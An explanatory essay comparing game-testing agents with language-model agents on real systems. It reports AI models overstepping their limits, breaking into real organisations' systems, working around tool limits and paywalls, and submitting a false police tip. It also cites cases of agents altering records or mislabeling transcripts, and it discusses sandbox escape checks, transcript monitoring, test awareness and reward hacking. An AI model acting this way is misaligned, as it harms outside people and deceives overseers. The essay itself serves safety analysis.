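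The simulated aircraft could not harm anybody, but several tests of language models in 2026 reached real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of them. The models were instructed to complete cybersecurity exercises in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the exercises to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

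In another case, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice, and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

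A third group of cases was milder but closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts them into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

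Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The best-documented case resembles a playtest. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of this only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks later. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

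Roblox's agent does much the same when it walks into a shop and tries to buy an apple. A game developer wants the agent to press the buy button, because the purchase disappears when the test ends.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. This change to a learned agent needs its own test, because a model that learned to stop at every obstacle would cause fewer incidents but also abandon tasks that a legitimate second attempt would have completed.

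### Records that the agent does not control

Buddy's harness at Riot Games uses the game engine's record to check whether a quest is complete. There is even more reason outside games not to rely on an agent's own account. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four cybersecurity incidents.

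An accurate record is useful only if someone reviews it. Anthropic first ran an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and a fourth incident, from January, was discovered in August while staff were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (about 2%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but a Claude model reviewed the work of Claude models, a weakness similar to the one in Riot's trials. People could check a random sample of the transcripts that each stage passed as harmless.

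The agent's transcript also cannot record everything its actions cause. The transcript could show that Claude had sent the police a form, but the police had to search their own records to learn that the tip had gone to spam and no further. In Dogwood, one log is enough because the action and its result both happen inside the game engine.

The lesson about independent records therefore holds outside games only if the agent cannot change the records and the developer has a way to get the missing part from whoever runs the other system. That organisation may not know it has anything to look for unless someone tells it.

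### Making the learned part narrow

EA gave its learned agents small jobs, such as flying a helicopter between waypoints, and left the rest to existing code. Feng and colleagues similarly limited their neural network, which outputs only the probability that one nearby vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre. A separate calculation chooses the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and all other traffic behaves normally. This kept the training manageable. It also made the results easier to interpret, because the researchers could calculate how much more likely each dangerous event was than in ordinary traffic.

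Narrow parts can still fail when they interact. The near collision between three aircraft came from how their systems coordinated. Each pair of systems agrees which aircraft will climb and which will descend, and with three aircraft these agreements can conflict. Testing one aircraft's system alone would not have exposed this, so anyone who uses a narrow learned part should also test it with the parts around it.

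The lesson of keeping the learned part narrow does not carry over directly to general language-model agents. People use these agents because they can read a page, write a program and decide what to do next, so the learned part makes nearly all the decisions. A developer can instead limit what the agent can access, as Riot did when it kept Buddy's tools away from the game's source code and the list of planted bugs.

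Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a control of this kind, which the company added after the first incidents. A classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks that action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A developer has to stop a false police tip before the agent sends it, whereas a game studio can wait until the next morning to read about an agent that fell through the floor of a level.

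Limits on access work only if they are configured correctly. Anthropic reviewed recent tests run inside its own isolation software and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though none led to a compromise of an outside system. The four cybersecurity incidents also began with a configuration mistake. The fixed code around an agent therefore needs testing as much as the agent does. EA had the same experience when its hockey agents' goals without a shot exposed a fault in the test harness.

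### Who decides what counts as a violation?

Some violations are easier to define outside games. Lee and colleagues could define a near collision by a precise distance, and Feng and colleagues counted any contact that caused death, injury or damage to property. A program can check both without knowing what a designer intended.

People still had to judge the results. Lee and colleagues sorted the near collisions by hand, discussed them with the developers and concluded that many were very rare in operation. The designers also had to choose between fewer near collisions and fewer unnecessary alerts. A search could not settle this choice, because it depends on how much risk is acceptable and how many false alerts pilots will tolerate before they pay less attention.

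With language-model agents, even defining misbehavior can be difficult because it depends on what the agent has permission to do. An agent in a cybersecurity exercise is supposed to break into the simulated network, but breaking into a real company's network is a violation, even though the actions may look identical in a transcript. Similarly, submitting a form can be what the user asked for or something the agent should have left to a person.

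Outside games, people must still decide what counts as a violation, but they have to do so earlier. EA's hockey developers could watch a strategy after the run and then decide whether it was an exploit. A developer who sends an agent onto real websites has to decide beforehand which forms it may submit. The people who receive those forms also have a stake in that decision. The Philadelphia police said technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement, whatever the purpose of the test.

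### What game studios can take for granted

If EA's agent flies a helicopter into a tower, the studio can restart the level. It can also repeat the flight a thousand times and record every position, using only computing time. These advantages explain much of why the agents worked in games, and developers of agents outside games have to create them or work without them.

Feng and colleagues tested a real Lincoln sedan on a physical track while a simulator supplied the other traffic. The car's software reacted to the virtual vehicles as if they were on the road, so the car could crash into one without a physical collision.

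Anthropic took a simpler route and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. This prevents another false tip, but an agent's behaviour on copied websites is weaker evidence of what it will do on real ones.

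Because failures during game testing have few consequences, studios can also run enough tests to estimate how often rare failures happen. An agent that causes harm once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without causing any. A studio that wants more certainty can run 30,000 tests and would expect about 30 failures, each of which may help it fix the game. Running the same tests on real websites would cause about 30 incidents.

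Another difference is that EA's helicopter policy cannot change its behaviour in response to being tested, because its inputs describe the flight but not the reason for it. A language model reads its instructions and can reason about whether a situation is real, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use, and bad behaviour may come from a belief that nothing is at stake.

The second explanation seems plausible for the cybersecurity incidents, since the models' instructions described a simulation. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. A belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain its actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the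 model to carry out a cyberattack.

Game testers also want agents to look for exploits, which is safe only inside a test environment. A studio can discard a small policy trained for this after the test, but a general model that has learned to look for loopholes may later write code or fill in forms for other people.

The November 2025 paper describes a partial remedy, which is to present cheating as acceptable during training. The model still learned to cheat, but its other misbehaviour largely disappeared. A studio that trains a language model to hunt for exploits might therefore benefit from stating in the instructions that finding them is the job, though none of the game papers tests this.
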